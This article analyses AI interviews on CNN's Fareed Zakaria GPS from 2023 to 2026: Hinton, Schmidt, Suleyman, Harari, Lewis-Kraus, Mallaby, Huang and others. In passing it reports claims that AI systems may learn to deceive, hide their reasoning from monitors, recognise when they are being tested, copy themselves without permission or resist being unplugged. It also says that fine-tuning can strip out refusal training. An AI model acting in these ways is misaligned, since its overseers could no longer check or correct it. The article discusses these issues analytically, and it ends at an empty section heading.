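# Artificial Intelligence on CNN's Fareed Zakaria GPS

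## The program and its September 2023 special on AI

*Fareed Zakaria GPS*, short for Global Public Square, is a weekly foreign-affairs program on the American news channel CNN. Its host, Fareed Zakaria, is a Mumbai-born journalist. He studied at Yale, earned a doctorate at Harvard, and edited *Foreign Affairs* and the international edition of *Newsweek*, according to a short biography by the Japanese publisher Asahi Press (2023). The program first aired on June 1, 2008. By its fifteenth anniversary, CNN (2023) counted close to 750 shows, with guests including Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin and Bono. In August 2026 it still aired on Sundays from 10 to 11 a.m. Eastern time (CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, 2026). CNN International carries the program abroad.

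An ordinary edition opens with "My Take", a commentary by Zakaria, followed by several interviews on unrelated news. Artificial intelligence is usually covered in one of those interviews. Zakaria reads a scripted introduction, brings on a single guest, and asks questions that mostly call for explanation. This format suits a guest whose idea takes ten minutes to lay out, but it leaves only Zakaria to raise objections. Some editions close with a "Last Look", a short piece that he delivers to camera.

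### Hinton's argument

CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023) gave two blocks of its June 11 edition to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks. These are programs loosely modeled on the brain that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Hinton had recently left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was also one of more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement, published that May, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

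Zakaria began with the history. Hinton said that researchers started using backpropagation in 1986, a method that traces a network's error back through its connections and corrects each one slightly. It worked less well than they had hoped, and they did not yet understand that it only needed more data and bigger computers. By 2006 they had both. In 2012 two of Hinton's students built a network that misidentified 15 percent of the objects in a large set of images, while earlier systems had never got below 25 percent. Throughout, Hinton assumed that the brain was the better machine and that engineers were trying to catch up. He told Zakaria that he had dropped this assumption "only a few months ago".

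His reason was that computers running identical copies of a neural network can share knowledge faster than people can. When one person explains something to another, the listener has to work out how to change the connections in their own brain so as to produce the same sentences. This is slow because a sentence holds little information. Each copy of a network processes different documents and adjusts its own connections. Since every connection has an exact counterpart in the other copies, they can combine their adjustments, and each copy ends up with what any of them has learned. Zakaria described this as averaging, and Hinton accepted the description. Ten thousand such copies are like ten thousand people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. Hinton said a human being would need thousands of years to take in as much data as GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been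 trained on.

This is a strong argument about how much these systems can know, but a weaker one that they will reason better than people. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that GPT needed, so the same comparison could suggest that the brain still has the better learning method and the machine simply has more text to learn from. Zakaria did not raise this point. Hinton said only that "maybe" the algorithm was already better than the brain, and that scaling it up would produce things smarter than us.

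Hinton then said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He allowed that dictators are sometimes less intelligent than the people they rule, but said both sides are "in the same league". The gap between machines and people would be much wider, and machines would learn to deceive. This was what he meant by the existential threat, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. He distinguished it from dangers that he considered huge but survivable: lost jobs and widening inequality, robot soldiers that make wars politically easier to start, fake news, and online echo chambers.

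Hinton's control argument rests on the lack of a precedent, but all the cases he could look through involve creatures that evolved. A few minutes later he named the fact that AI systems did not evolve as our "one advantage". Humans are aggressive because they come from small warring tribes, and machines need not be. If that difference is large enough to offer hope, it also makes the record of evolved creatures a poorer guide to what machines will do. The worry is still reasonable, but more as a reason for caution than as a prediction.

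Hinton had no solution that satisfied him. He said climate change at least has a simple one, which is to stop burning carbon. Zakaria pointed out that ChatGPT already gave careful answers on sensitive subjects and refused to explain how to build a nuclear weapon. Speaking as a programmer, Hinton replied that putting guardrails (training or filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) around a program that wants to do the wrong thing is "a losing proposition", because the designers have to think of every way it might go wrong. He thought it far better to start from ethical principles and build on them. But he said defense departments want robots that kill, and he could not see how that fitted with the principles.

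Hinton did offer "one piece of good news". He said the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war even during the Cold War because it was plainly bad for both, and no government wants AI to wipe out its own people. The parallel is imperfect because neither side had much to gain from a nuclear war, while better AI brings profit and military advantage at every step before it becomes dangerous. Asked whether states could agree on principles of this kind, Hinton called it a hope and said nobody knew if it would work. When Zakaria asked if he would work on the problem himself, Hinton said, "I think I'm too old to solve new problems." He was planning to retire.

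Two months later, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023) considered the opposing view, that fears about AI chatbots were overblown, in a segment on August 13. The guest, physicist Michio Kaku, had a new book out on quantum computing. Kaku thought the media were "hyperventilating". He said a chatbot is "a glorified tape recorder" that takes snippets of human writing from the web, splices them together and passes them off as its own, with no grasp of what is true. Zakaria did not follow up, and the two spent the rest of the segment on quantum computers.

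So extinction never came up, but Kaku's claim does bear on an early step in Hinton's argument, his expectation that machines will become smarter than us. If a system can only rearrange what people have already written, giving it more text will not make it smarter than people, and Hinton's argument fails at that step. An interviewer could have built a good segment on their disagreement, but neither man heard the other's case on the program.

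### The September special

CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023) devoted its full hour on September 3 to "Artificial Intelligence: Its Promise and Peril". Zakaria had promoted the special on August 20, when CNN (2023) announced it for the following Sunday, but it premiered a week later than planned, on Labor Day weekend. In its press release, CNN (2023) promised a new hour in which Zakaria "debunks the myths" and interviews experts individually.

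One of the four interviews, with Hinton, was a shortened version of the June recording with a lightly rewritten introduction ("last month" had become "in May"). The press release did not mention this, and Zakaria did not tell viewers. The other three interviews seem to have been new. On July 16, CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023) had interviewed Eric Schmidt, the special's first guest, about drones in Ukraine. On April 2, CNN (2023) had broadcast a long conversation with the film director James Cameron about his films, dreams, submarine and diet, but it included none of the exchanges on AI that went into the special. The August 20 trailer showed a part of the interview about AI art that the special left out.

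Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and had written a book on AI with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Zakaria told viewers, as he had in July, that he was a senior adviser at Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic initiative. He was right to disclose this, and the interview was friendly but substantive. His most skeptical question was why there were still no self-driving cars if AI was so great. Schmidt answered that the applications people were celebrating all made mistakes, and that nobody dies when a chatbot urges a reporter to leave his wife, but that the error rate in a car has to be very low.

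Zakaria did not press Schmidt on regulation, though Schmidt's earlier comments gave him reason to. In May, as Christiaan Hetzner (2023) reported in *Fortune*, Schmidt had argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave the job to the companies. On the special, he was "now convinced" that governments would regulate frontier models, the most capable models of the day, because they were too powerful and too dangerous. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since one can expect rules without wanting them, but viewers might have wanted to know what had happened in between.

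Schmidt began by predicting that in perhaps five years AI might be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version helps to build a better one. Zakaria asked about the best-known example of what could then go wrong, in which a machine told to make paper clips runs out of material and ends up killing people because it is pursuing that single goal. Schmidt called this a "wrong objective function". An objective function is the measure of success that training pushes a system to increase. He proposed adding conditions, so that the machine would make as many paper clips as possible while using no more energy than is available, harming nobody, and making money. He mentioned that the AI company Anthropic had written a "constitution" for its model in this spirit. In his own example, a system told to learn everything starts harmlessly by e-mailing physics professors, but later steals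 electricity from the hospital next door. Schmidt's point was that someone has to write down the permissions that people leave unspoken.

Hinton's objection to guardrails applies to most of this, because whoever writes the list has to anticipate the hospital case and every other one. A constitution of general principles comes closer to what Hinton wanted, though neither man said how to check that a model has really learned them. The two men gave conflicting advice on the central technical problem in back-to-back interviews within the same hour, and the program didn't point this out.

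Schmidt was more concrete about misuse. He worried less about the frontier models than about what he called open source models, such as Meta's Llama. These are more precisely called open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Llama was roughly a tenth the size and cost of the largest systems, and he estimated that engineers could reproduce a frontier ability cheaply within two or three years. If one such ability were designing a pathogen that could kill a million people, it could reach someone like Osama bin Laden. Even if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, anyone with the weights could train it further until it stopped refusing, and the developer could not recall the copy. This danger requires only a capable model and a malicious user, not superintelligence, and it was the best-supported warning in the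 hour.

It also undercuts what Schmidt said next. Zakaria asked whether a machine might override its own kill switch, as the computer HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "You can always unplug them," Schmidt said. He pictured one guard with a machine gun to protect the computer and a second there only to switch it off on the president's order. He said the dangerous systems would be very large and few, so militaries and security agencies could monitor them, much as governments now notify one another before they launch a rocket. Zakaria compared this to a second nuclear football. These safeguards depend on dangerous abilities staying inside a handful of huge installations, because a guard could not switch off downloaded copies, but Schmidt had just explained why the abilities would not stay there for more than two or three years.

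Hinton had described a second difficulty with unplugging in June: someone has to notice that a system needs to be unplugged, and a system that can deceive may keep them from noticing. CNN's editors cut his prediction that machines would learn to deceive from the special, along with his account of how identical copies share what they learn and his remark that no less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. They also cut the early history and his admission at the end that nobody knew whether cooperation would work. They kept his change of mind, the list of dangers, the comparison with climate change, the passage on guardrails and the hope for cooperation between states. The only question about control was in the opening montage, where Hinton asks "will we be able to control it?", a line that appears in neither transcript of the interview proper. The special showed a famous scientist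 who believed that machines would soon be smarter than people and might replace them, but it left out most of his reasons. His segment ran about six minutes, and the art segment later in the hour ran about nine.

The transcripts also differ even where they cover the same recording. In CNN's June version, Hinton expects states to cooperate on the existential threat and "not with the other threats". The September version has "and all of the other threats", which reverses his point. The June version must be right, since he had just complained that defense departments want killer robots, so it is the better source for quoting him on cooperation.

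James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, said that he was a little more scared than excited about AI. His crews used small AI tools to transfer an actor's facial performance to a computer-generated character. He was scared of deepfakes, fabricated videos that look entirely real. He said that people will soon have no way to know that an event took place unless they were physically there. He and Zakaria also talked about trusting answers that no one can explain, a question Zakaria has returned to with other guests.

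Their exchange blurred the difference between AGI and superintelligence. When Cameron mentioned AGI, Zakaria told viewers that it stands for artificial general intelligence, "which is kind of like" superintelligence. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across most mental work, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Hinton's fear concerns superintelligence, and AGI could arrive years earlier, so a viewer who equates the two will misread most forecasts in the field. Cameron then wondered whether a hidden AGI might already be manipulating people through their phones, adding, "We wouldn't know." No evidence could count against that idea, so Zakaria should have asked what evidence supported it, but he instead suggested that we might be living in a simulation.

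The last guests were the artist Refik Anadol and Michelle Kuo, a curator at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Anadol's *Unsupervised*, a screen 24 feet square in the museum's lobby, showed constantly changing images from a model he had trained on data about nearly 90,000 works in the collection. Zakaria asked Kuo whether this was elaborate cut and paste, as people said of ChatGPT. Kaku had made nearly the same complaint three weeks before. Kuo said no, and explained that the model arranges the works on a kind of map, with similar ones close together, and then generates images for the gaps. Her explanation is a fair lay description of how such a model can produce something new, and it answers the tape-recorder charge better than anything else the program broadcast that summer. Kuo's warning against knee-jerk "fear or euphoria" was the closest the special came to dissent. No guest disputed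 the risk of extinction, although many computer scientists did in 2023, and this was a serious omission for an hour that promised to debunk myths.

### Schmidt's forecast, three years on

Schmidt's five-year forecast, which runs to around September 2028, covered two developments. The first was a system that can "learn something new and act on it". He called this tool use, a term that normally means a model operating other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. That part came true early, and AI agents now do it routinely. The second, recursive self-improvement, would require AI to do enough AI research to speed up the development of its own successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

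The best available measure, though indirect, is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then looked for the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour. By the start of 2026, when one of the method's inventors discussed it on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. A tape recorder of the kind Kaku described, splicing together snippets from the web, could not finish a piece of programming that takes a skilled person most of a working day. In a more recent report, METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as growing fast and increasingly hard to measure.

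Most AI research projects last months. In its pilot study on research acceleration, METR thought that AI agents might match human researchers on hard projects of that length within ten years if the trend continued. Schmidt's deadline is sooner, but the horizon grew nearly fivefold in about ten months. If that pace holds, which is not certain, it would pass 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work, by September 2028. On this evidence, Schmidt's guess, which he called speculation, looks reasonable.

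The prediction has not come true yet, and the time horizon alone could not show whether it had. The time horizon is measured mostly on software tasks that somebody has already defined, while much of research is deciding which questions are worth asking. A model might also do months of useful work without speeding up the arrival of the next model, if computing power or slow experiments hold up progress. Finding out requires looking inside the companies, which METR has begun to do with an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

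## Interviews on who should control AI

Eric Schmidt told Zakaria in 2023 that people could always unplug a dangerous machine. Over the next three years, Zakaria and his guests repeatedly discussed whether that was true and who would do the unplugging. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman thought engineers could build an off switch if they made it a priority. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wanted laws, and the writer Sebastian Mallaby wanted public bodies to vet models before release. The reporter Gideon Lewis-Kraus said Anthropic was already trying to give its model a character that would make it safe.

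### Suleyman and the kill switch

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. By January 7, 2024, when CNN broadcast his interview, he was running Inflection AI, a newer company, and promoting a book, *The Coming Wave*. Zakaria told viewers about both and called the book terrific. Suleyman argued that the danger from AI was real, which his book's case depended on, and that it was manageable, which his company's business depended on.

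The first half was about what AI would do for people. Suleyman said networks had first learned to classify things, such as the animals in a picture. He said a network that can tell a zebra from a dog can also draw a purple zebra with blue wings. He expected the next systems to be interactive, using tools and even telephoning people on a user's behalf. Zakaria gave the example of an AI that buys the ticket for a trip to London and books the hotel and the restaurant. Suleyman agreed, and also expected AI to help people decide whether to move an elderly parent into a care home or have a serious operation. His company had trained its chatbot, Pi, to be a good listener, and he thought hundreds of millions of people would soon have such a companion.

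After the commercial break Suleyman said, "We don't want AIs to have autonomy in our world." He added that they should have no rights and that nobody wanted "new digital citizens hanging around in our everyday society". This is hard to reconcile with the first half of the interview. An assistant that spends money, phones strangers and advises on surgery has a good deal of autonomy, and a companion for lonely people comes close to being a digital citizen. He probably meant that such systems should act only within limits that people set. That is reasonable, but how much autonomy they would have depends on those limits, and he didn't say where he would draw them.

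Zakaria asked whether control was as simple as having a kill switch. Suleyman believed it would be possible "if we focus on it", and said that researchers, governments, private companies and open source developers would all need to do so. He was more careful in his answer than Schmidt, but did not describe the switch or address the problem of downloaded copies. He compared the task with containing nuclear power, keeping planes in the air and making cars safe. In all three industries, public regulators set standards and can order unsafe equipment out of service, so his examples support regulation more than a kill switch.

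He then said that models had "actually got easier to control" as they had grown, making fewer things up, showing less bias and following instructions more closely. That left open whose instructions they should follow and who would check that they did.

Suleyman was right that larger models follow instructions better, but he was generalizing from chatbots whose mistakes were mostly easy to see. Control also requires noticing when a system isn't following instructions, and that has become harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that new models solve more hard problems without writing out readable reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

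About ten weeks after the broadcast, he left Inflection to run Microsoft AI, Microsoft's consumer AI division. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in *THE Journal* that month, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

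As written, this is close to what Suleyman told Zakaria. But a rule about accepting shutdown, unlike a kill switch, works only if the model has learned it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A company's code for its own models also cannot settle who should do the checking.

### Trusting answers that nobody can explain

In that interview, Zakaria raised a question he credited to Schmidt and Henry Kissinger. Before the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that set reason above religious authority, people attributed what they did not understand to divine forces. They believed, for example, that the sun rose because a god drove his chariot across the sky. Now an AI will diagnose a patient with cancer after a computation too large for any doctor to follow. Zakaria said people will look up to a black box as they once looked up to God, and that in both cases "we're believing,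 not actually understanding".

Suleyman called this a real risk and said we have to rely on reason. But he also said "we are all behaviorists today", meaning that we judge one another by what we do. He said he could not see inside Zakaria's mind, so he relied on what Zakaria said and did and whether it stayed consistent over time. He thought most trust between people worked this way. He accepted that we might hold AI to a higher standard, then turned to its benefits. He cited models that read chest X-rays and mammograms as well as people do, and predicted that a world-class diagnosis would be essentially free within ten years.

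Suleyman's answer is a good one for diagnosis. An experienced radiologist cannot always say why a shadow looks wrong, but a hospital can check the radiologist's readings against later biopsies. It can check a program the same way, and trusting the program on that basis is a matter of reason rather than faith. But such checks show only when to rely on the program, and Zakaria had asked what happens to human understanding. Someone who believed in the sun's chariot could predict every sunrise correctly and still not know what the sun was.

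Even as an account of trust, the argument works less well for control than for medicine, because it depends on a system behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test. A tumor can't suspect a biopsy, but in one set of the UK institute's tests, a recent Anthropic model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. If a model can guess when someone is examining it, its good conduct in the examination is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

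### Claude's constitution

Zakaria returned to the black box problem on February 15, 2026, when CNN aired his interview with Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*. Lewis-Kraus had spent about six months reporting on Anthropic and had visited its headquarters repeatedly. He was a useful source because he had no product to defend. Zakaria was struck by how much chatbots had improved in two years and asked how the people who design them could fail to understand why they work.

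Lewis-Kraus said that a traditional program consists of explicit instructions, such as "if X happens, do Y." A language model instead finds patterns in an enormous amount of text and draws inferences from them, a little like a child learning to generalize about the world. Its designers chose the training method and most of the text, but they did not write the generalizations and cannot always predict them. A model that has learned to finish sentences has also learned to recognize genres, so it continues a text in the role and genre the opening suggests.

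Zakaria then asked about Claude's "soul". Lewis-Kraus said Anthropic's staff used the word loosely for the character they wanted the model to have. They informally called the text describing that character the soul document, and later published a tidied version as a constitution. The company starts with a base model, which he called an "undisciplined engine" for producing language. It will continue almost any sentence, including ones Anthropic doesn't want completed, such as some about biological hazards. Trainers could correct each bad answer as it appears, but he compared that to whack-a-mole. Instead, they tell the model to finish sentences as an honest and harmless speaker would, and rely on its ability to generalize to apply those virtues in cases nobody listed. He thought this was closer to teaching a person.

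The method partly answers Hinton's complaint about guardrails, but it depends on a process that Lewis-Kraus had just said nobody fully understands. A model might learn honesty from the document, or it might learn only how an honest character talks, as an actor would, and the two could look identical in ordinary conversation. Anthropic has to watch what Claude does to tell them apart, so it faces the same difficulty as Suleyman's behaviorism.

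Zakaria ended by asking Lewis-Kraus whether all this had left him scared or optimistic. He said he had come home from his first trip in "absolute terror" and from a later one with some of the staff's exhilaration. He thought it was fine to feel both, since the people building the models did too. He described his mood honestly, but the interview ended without anyone asking why a private company should be the one to write the constitution.

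### Harari and the case for laws

Harari had already argued that companies should not be left to set such rules themselves. CNN broadcast his interview on September 8, 2024, shortly before he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks. When Zakaria asked how AI compared with Gutenberg's printing press, Harari said AI was the first technology that "isn't a tool, it's an agent". A press could only copy people's ideas, whereas AI can write new texts and decide what to print, so it could escape human control.

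In 2024 this sounded like an exaggeration, because most chatbots did nothing until someone typed a question. It is more accurate now that AI agents work for hours on tasks a person has only outlined, making many small decisions along the way. These agents are closer to Harari's description than to the AI without autonomy that Suleyman wanted.

Most of the conversation was about truth. Zakaria said that reporting is expensive because outlets like CNN and *The New York Times* have to pay reporters and fact-checkers, while junk needs neither. Harari added that the truth is often complicated and painful, whereas fiction can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. Social media companies made this worse with algorithms that promote whatever holds people's attention. Until recently those algorithms could only choose among things that people had made. Now AI can make the content as well,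 and Harari expected it to do so better than most people within five or ten years.

The argument about cost is sound but incomplete, and neither man had much reason to test it, since Zakaria works for CNN and Harari was agreeing that CNN does valuable work. AI also makes fact-checking cheaper, and readers who see many fakes may rely more on the outlets they trust. Harari's argument depends on his assumption, which may be true, that AI helps falsehood more than it helps fact-checking.

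Harari wanted to regulate algorithms and bots while leaving human speech alone. "Freedom of speech is a human right," he said. "It is not a bot right." But bots usually publish for somebody, and a campaigner who has a chatbot write a hundred letters to a newspaper is also exercising a right to speak. Two months before the interview, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression by the company, although the justices left open the case of feeds that only follow what users click on. Harari did not separate requiring bots to identify themselves from telling a company how to rank posts, though the first would be easier to defend.

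Zakaria wondered if "we are kidding ourselves" and AI would advance whatever governments did, like the industrial revolution. Harari replied that governments had regulated the industrial revolution too. Factories and mines once employed small children, and governments eventually passed laws that sent children to school instead.

This works as a reply to fatalism, but the history also shows how slowly regulation can arrive. Britain's Mines Act of 1842, which barred boys under ten from working underground, came some eighty years after the industrial revolution began. Regulators of AI have less time, and what they need to inspect is much harder to see than children in a mine, whom an inspector could go down and count.

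### Who gets to use Mythos

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public for fear that hackers would use it. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies and organizations so they could repair their systems first. On April 26 CNN broadcast Zakaria's interview about this with Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Mallaby had just published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis.

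Zakaria had read that Britain had access and Germany did not. He asked whether Anthropic should be deciding that and, "if not them, who?" Mallaby said it felt crazy for a five-year-old start-up to admit forty organizations to its "protective castle" and leave everyone else unprotected. He did not think a private company could hold that position for long, and he wanted governments to step in.

Zakaria raised the usual objection that governments are too slow and understand too little, and that Europe had held back its own AI industry with rules. Mallaby replied that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the United States, Britain, Japan and others set up national institutes to study the safety of AI models. He saw these as the beginnings of something like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. Such bodies would examine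 models, forbid the release of dangerous ones, and work together across borders. "It wasn't there yet," he said, and in 2025 progress stopped while the technology kept advancing.

The record partly supports him. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release, which is quick for governments. But "stopped" is too strong for Britain, whose institute still tests models and publishes its findings. It can't act as a regulator, though, because it has no legal power to keep a model off the market.

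More fundamentally, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a product, but Anthropic had already decided not to sell this one, and Zakaria was asking who should get it in the meantime. The ability to find security holes helps defenders as much as attackers, so any rule about access also determines whose systems get repaired first. A vetting body modeled on the FDA would not have chosen between Britain and Germany. That choice would require something closer to an agreement among governments about sharing a dangerous technology. Mallaby came nearer to this idea when he compared AI with nuclear material in the 1960s.

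He also said that good behavior by a few firms would not be enough, because other laboratories, including the Chinese ones, release open-weight models. Mallaby, who criticized US chip restrictions on China, said Washington had to work with Beijing to keep such models away from terrorists and criminals.

Zakaria said Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were scientists with real ethical concerns, while the others in the race were businessmen "in it for the money". Mallaby thought Sam Altman and Elon Musk had been sincere about safety when they founded OpenAI but had since become more opportunistic. He took some comfort from OpenAI not having resisted the Biden administration's safety orders. This is weak evidence, because a company that accepts mild rules may oppose stricter ones under the next president. A firm run by ethical scientists also still answers to its investors.

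Access widened sooner than the castle image suggested. On June 9, about six weeks after the interview, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a model of the same class that anyone could use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. But Anthropic made each of these decisions itself, and it receives the applications.

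### The pope's encyclical

On May 31, 2026, Bianna Golodryga, filling in for Zakaria, interviewed Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and ethics professor who advises the Vatican and the Italian government on AI. They discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching), which is 42,000 words long. CNN billed the segment with the line that Leo "calls to 'disarm' A.I." Golodryga used the word "disarm" in her introduction, but Benanti did not, and viewers did not learn what disarming AI would involve.

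Golodryga raised an objection in nearly every question. She noted that Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had applauded the encyclical on stage at the Vatican, and asked whether the industry was listening or this was for show. Benanti said the Church preferred dialogue to taking sides, and pointed out that Olah's words differed from the encyclical's. When she asked how realistic it was to want the technology to slow down, he admitted that there was great financial pressure against it, but asked who would buy anything once businesses had no more workers. He said the future was not yet written and the Church was betting that people "can guardrail a little bit".

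She then quoted a Catholic writer in *The New York Times* who found the pope's warnings "disappointingly measured" and asked why he had not rejected AI altogether. Benanti recalled the Church's mistake over Galileo's telescope, which he dated to the fifteenth century, more than a hundred years too early. He made a better comparison with Leo XIII, the industrial-age pope whose name the present pope took. Benanti said the problem in Leo's time was that steam power was concentrated in a few hands. He said computing power is now concentrated in the same way and has to be "domesticated" so that it can exist within a democracy.

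Benanti's argument shifts the problem from the machine to its owners. A perfect kill switch would not satisfy him if four or five companies held all the switches, and neither would a wise constitution written by one of them. His concern applies Mallaby's complaint about the castle to the whole industry rather than to one model. Mallaby had an institution in mind, but Benanti named none, and Golodryga ran out of time before asking who would do the domesticating.

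The US government, the obvious candidate to control AI and the one Mallaby favored, has been reluctant. In July Mallaby set out his argument again on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). He said American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but that these aims conflict and Washington's piecemeal fixes would not be enough. Amodei, whose company Mallaby thought had too much power, has asked for restraint. In September he published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly advancing technology* (2026).

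## Interviews on the US–China race and chip export controls

Washington's wish to stay ahead of China helps explain its reluctance to restrain American AI companies. It is also the reason for the export controls, which limit the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Training and running large models takes an enormous amount of computation, and the American company Nvidia designs the best chips for it. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened them a year later, gives the aim as keeping China from getting technology to modernize its military. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the bureau had widened this aim and wanted to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced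 models on American chips at all. A country can be far behind in computing power but close behind in models, and Zakaria's guests did not always make clear which they were comparing.

### Schmidt on why being first matters

On November 24, 2024, CNN broadcast another interview with Eric Schmidt, who was promoting *Genesis*, a book on AI he wrote with Craig Mundie and the late Henry Kissinger. Zakaria again disclosed that he advised Schmidt's philanthropic ventures. Schmidt recalled telling him on the program two years earlier that America had a two-year advantage over China. "It looks like it's over," he now said. Despite the export controls, Chinese companies had released three models in the past month that he considered as powerful as the American ones. He wasn't sure how they had done it, but pointed to China's money and talent.

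Schmidt cared who was ahead because of recursive self-improvement, which he had forecast in 2023. He said programmers were using AI for roughly half of their coding, and most people expected it to write most programs eventually. Once a program can rewrite itself, he argued, it will improve much faster than people can, and whoever reaches that point first can "stay even farther ahead". If that were China, he said, the technology would reflect undemocratic values and strengthen a government with no rivals at home.

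A lead could grow in this way even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If the ability of the best models doubles every six months, the leader has twice the follower's ability. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same delay puts the leader six doublings ahead, with 64 times the follower's ability.

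For this to happen, progress has to keep accelerating, which a shortage of chips or slow experiments could prevent. The leader also has to keep its discoveries to itself. Schmidt gave reason to doubt that when he said a two-year lead had disappeared in two years. Zakaria did not raise this objection, to which Schmidt could have replied that self-improvement hadn't started yet.

Schmidt also named three "trigger points" at which people should worry: when a system begins to learn on its own, when AI agents talk to each other in languages people cannot read, making them impossible to monitor, and when a system copies itself without permission. Unplugging, the safeguard Schmidt had relied on in 2023, would not stop a system that can copy itself.

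Schmidt did not say what anyone should do if one of these signs appeared. A system learning on its own is very close to the self-improving AI that he wanted America to build before China, and a government that expects the winner to stay ahead permanently has a strong reason to continue despite the signs. Schmidt gave the warning and the case for racing within a few minutes of each other, and Zakaria did not ask which should take priority.

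### Huang's case against the controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, took nearly the opposite view of the race in an interview that CNN aired on July 13, 2025. Nvidia had just become the first company worth $4 trillion. Zakaria noted that three administrations in a row had tried to deny China the most powerful chips and asked Huang why he thought this had backfired.

Huang said that depriving someone of technology "is not a goal. It's a tactic." He said the goal was American leadership, by which he meant a world that builds its AI on American chips and software, much as it uses the dollar for trade. He said half of the world's AI developers were Chinese, and that if they had to build on something else, the American system could not become the global standard.

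Selling to China would also be good for Nvidia. The company had made about $17 billion in sales there in its previous financial year, about 13 percent of its revenue, and the controls were closing off that market. Within days of the broadcast, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Zakaria mentioned that the chips were Huang's but did not ask how much money was at stake.

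Zakaria's best challenge was that the Chinese military might use Nvidia's chips to improve its weapons. "We don't have to worry about that," Huang said. He argued that no army would build on a rival's technology, because the rival could cut off the supply at any time, and that China already had plenty of its own supercomputers.

But an army can use foreign chips without depending on them, since a model trained on Nvidia's chips keeps working after deliveries stop. Reuters reported in January 2024, citing Chinese tender documents, that military bodies were among the buyers of small batches of banned Nvidia chips. Huang's reasoning also weakens his larger plan. If the risk of a cutoff would keep the Chinese army away from American technology, it should also worry the Chinese companies he hoped to keep as customers.

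Zakaria then asked whether it mattered who got there first. Huang had compared AI to electricity, which the Soviet Union had used without inventing. A company that wants to improve its sales force can choose an American model or a Chinese one such as DeepSeek's. Huang said he didn't think being first mattered "in the final analysis," but he thought Americans should want to be the best anyway.

He has some support from Sebastian Mallaby, who argued on his Council on Foreign Relations podcast in July 2026 that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The comparison with electricity fits the AI a sales team uses, but not the AI Schmidt had in mind, which, unlike a power station, could design a better version of itself. Timing also matters more than Huang allowed if he hopes for an American standard, since developers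 who have learned one system are reluctant to switch.

Zakaria said he had asked Bill Gates whether the bans had been counterproductive by spurring China to develop its own high-end industry, and that Gates had said yes. Zakaria did not give Gates's reasons, so this added little beyond a famous name. Huang answered by analogy, saying that a recent ban on rare earth minerals had pushed American industry to find its own supplies as fast as it could. Zakaria concluded that the chip bans must have the same effect on China.

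The analogy is convincing about motives, because a country that loses a supplier will try to replace it. Whether it succeeds depends on its tools. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so Chinese companies are trying to replace Nvidia without the best equipment.

### Mallaby and the cost to cooperation

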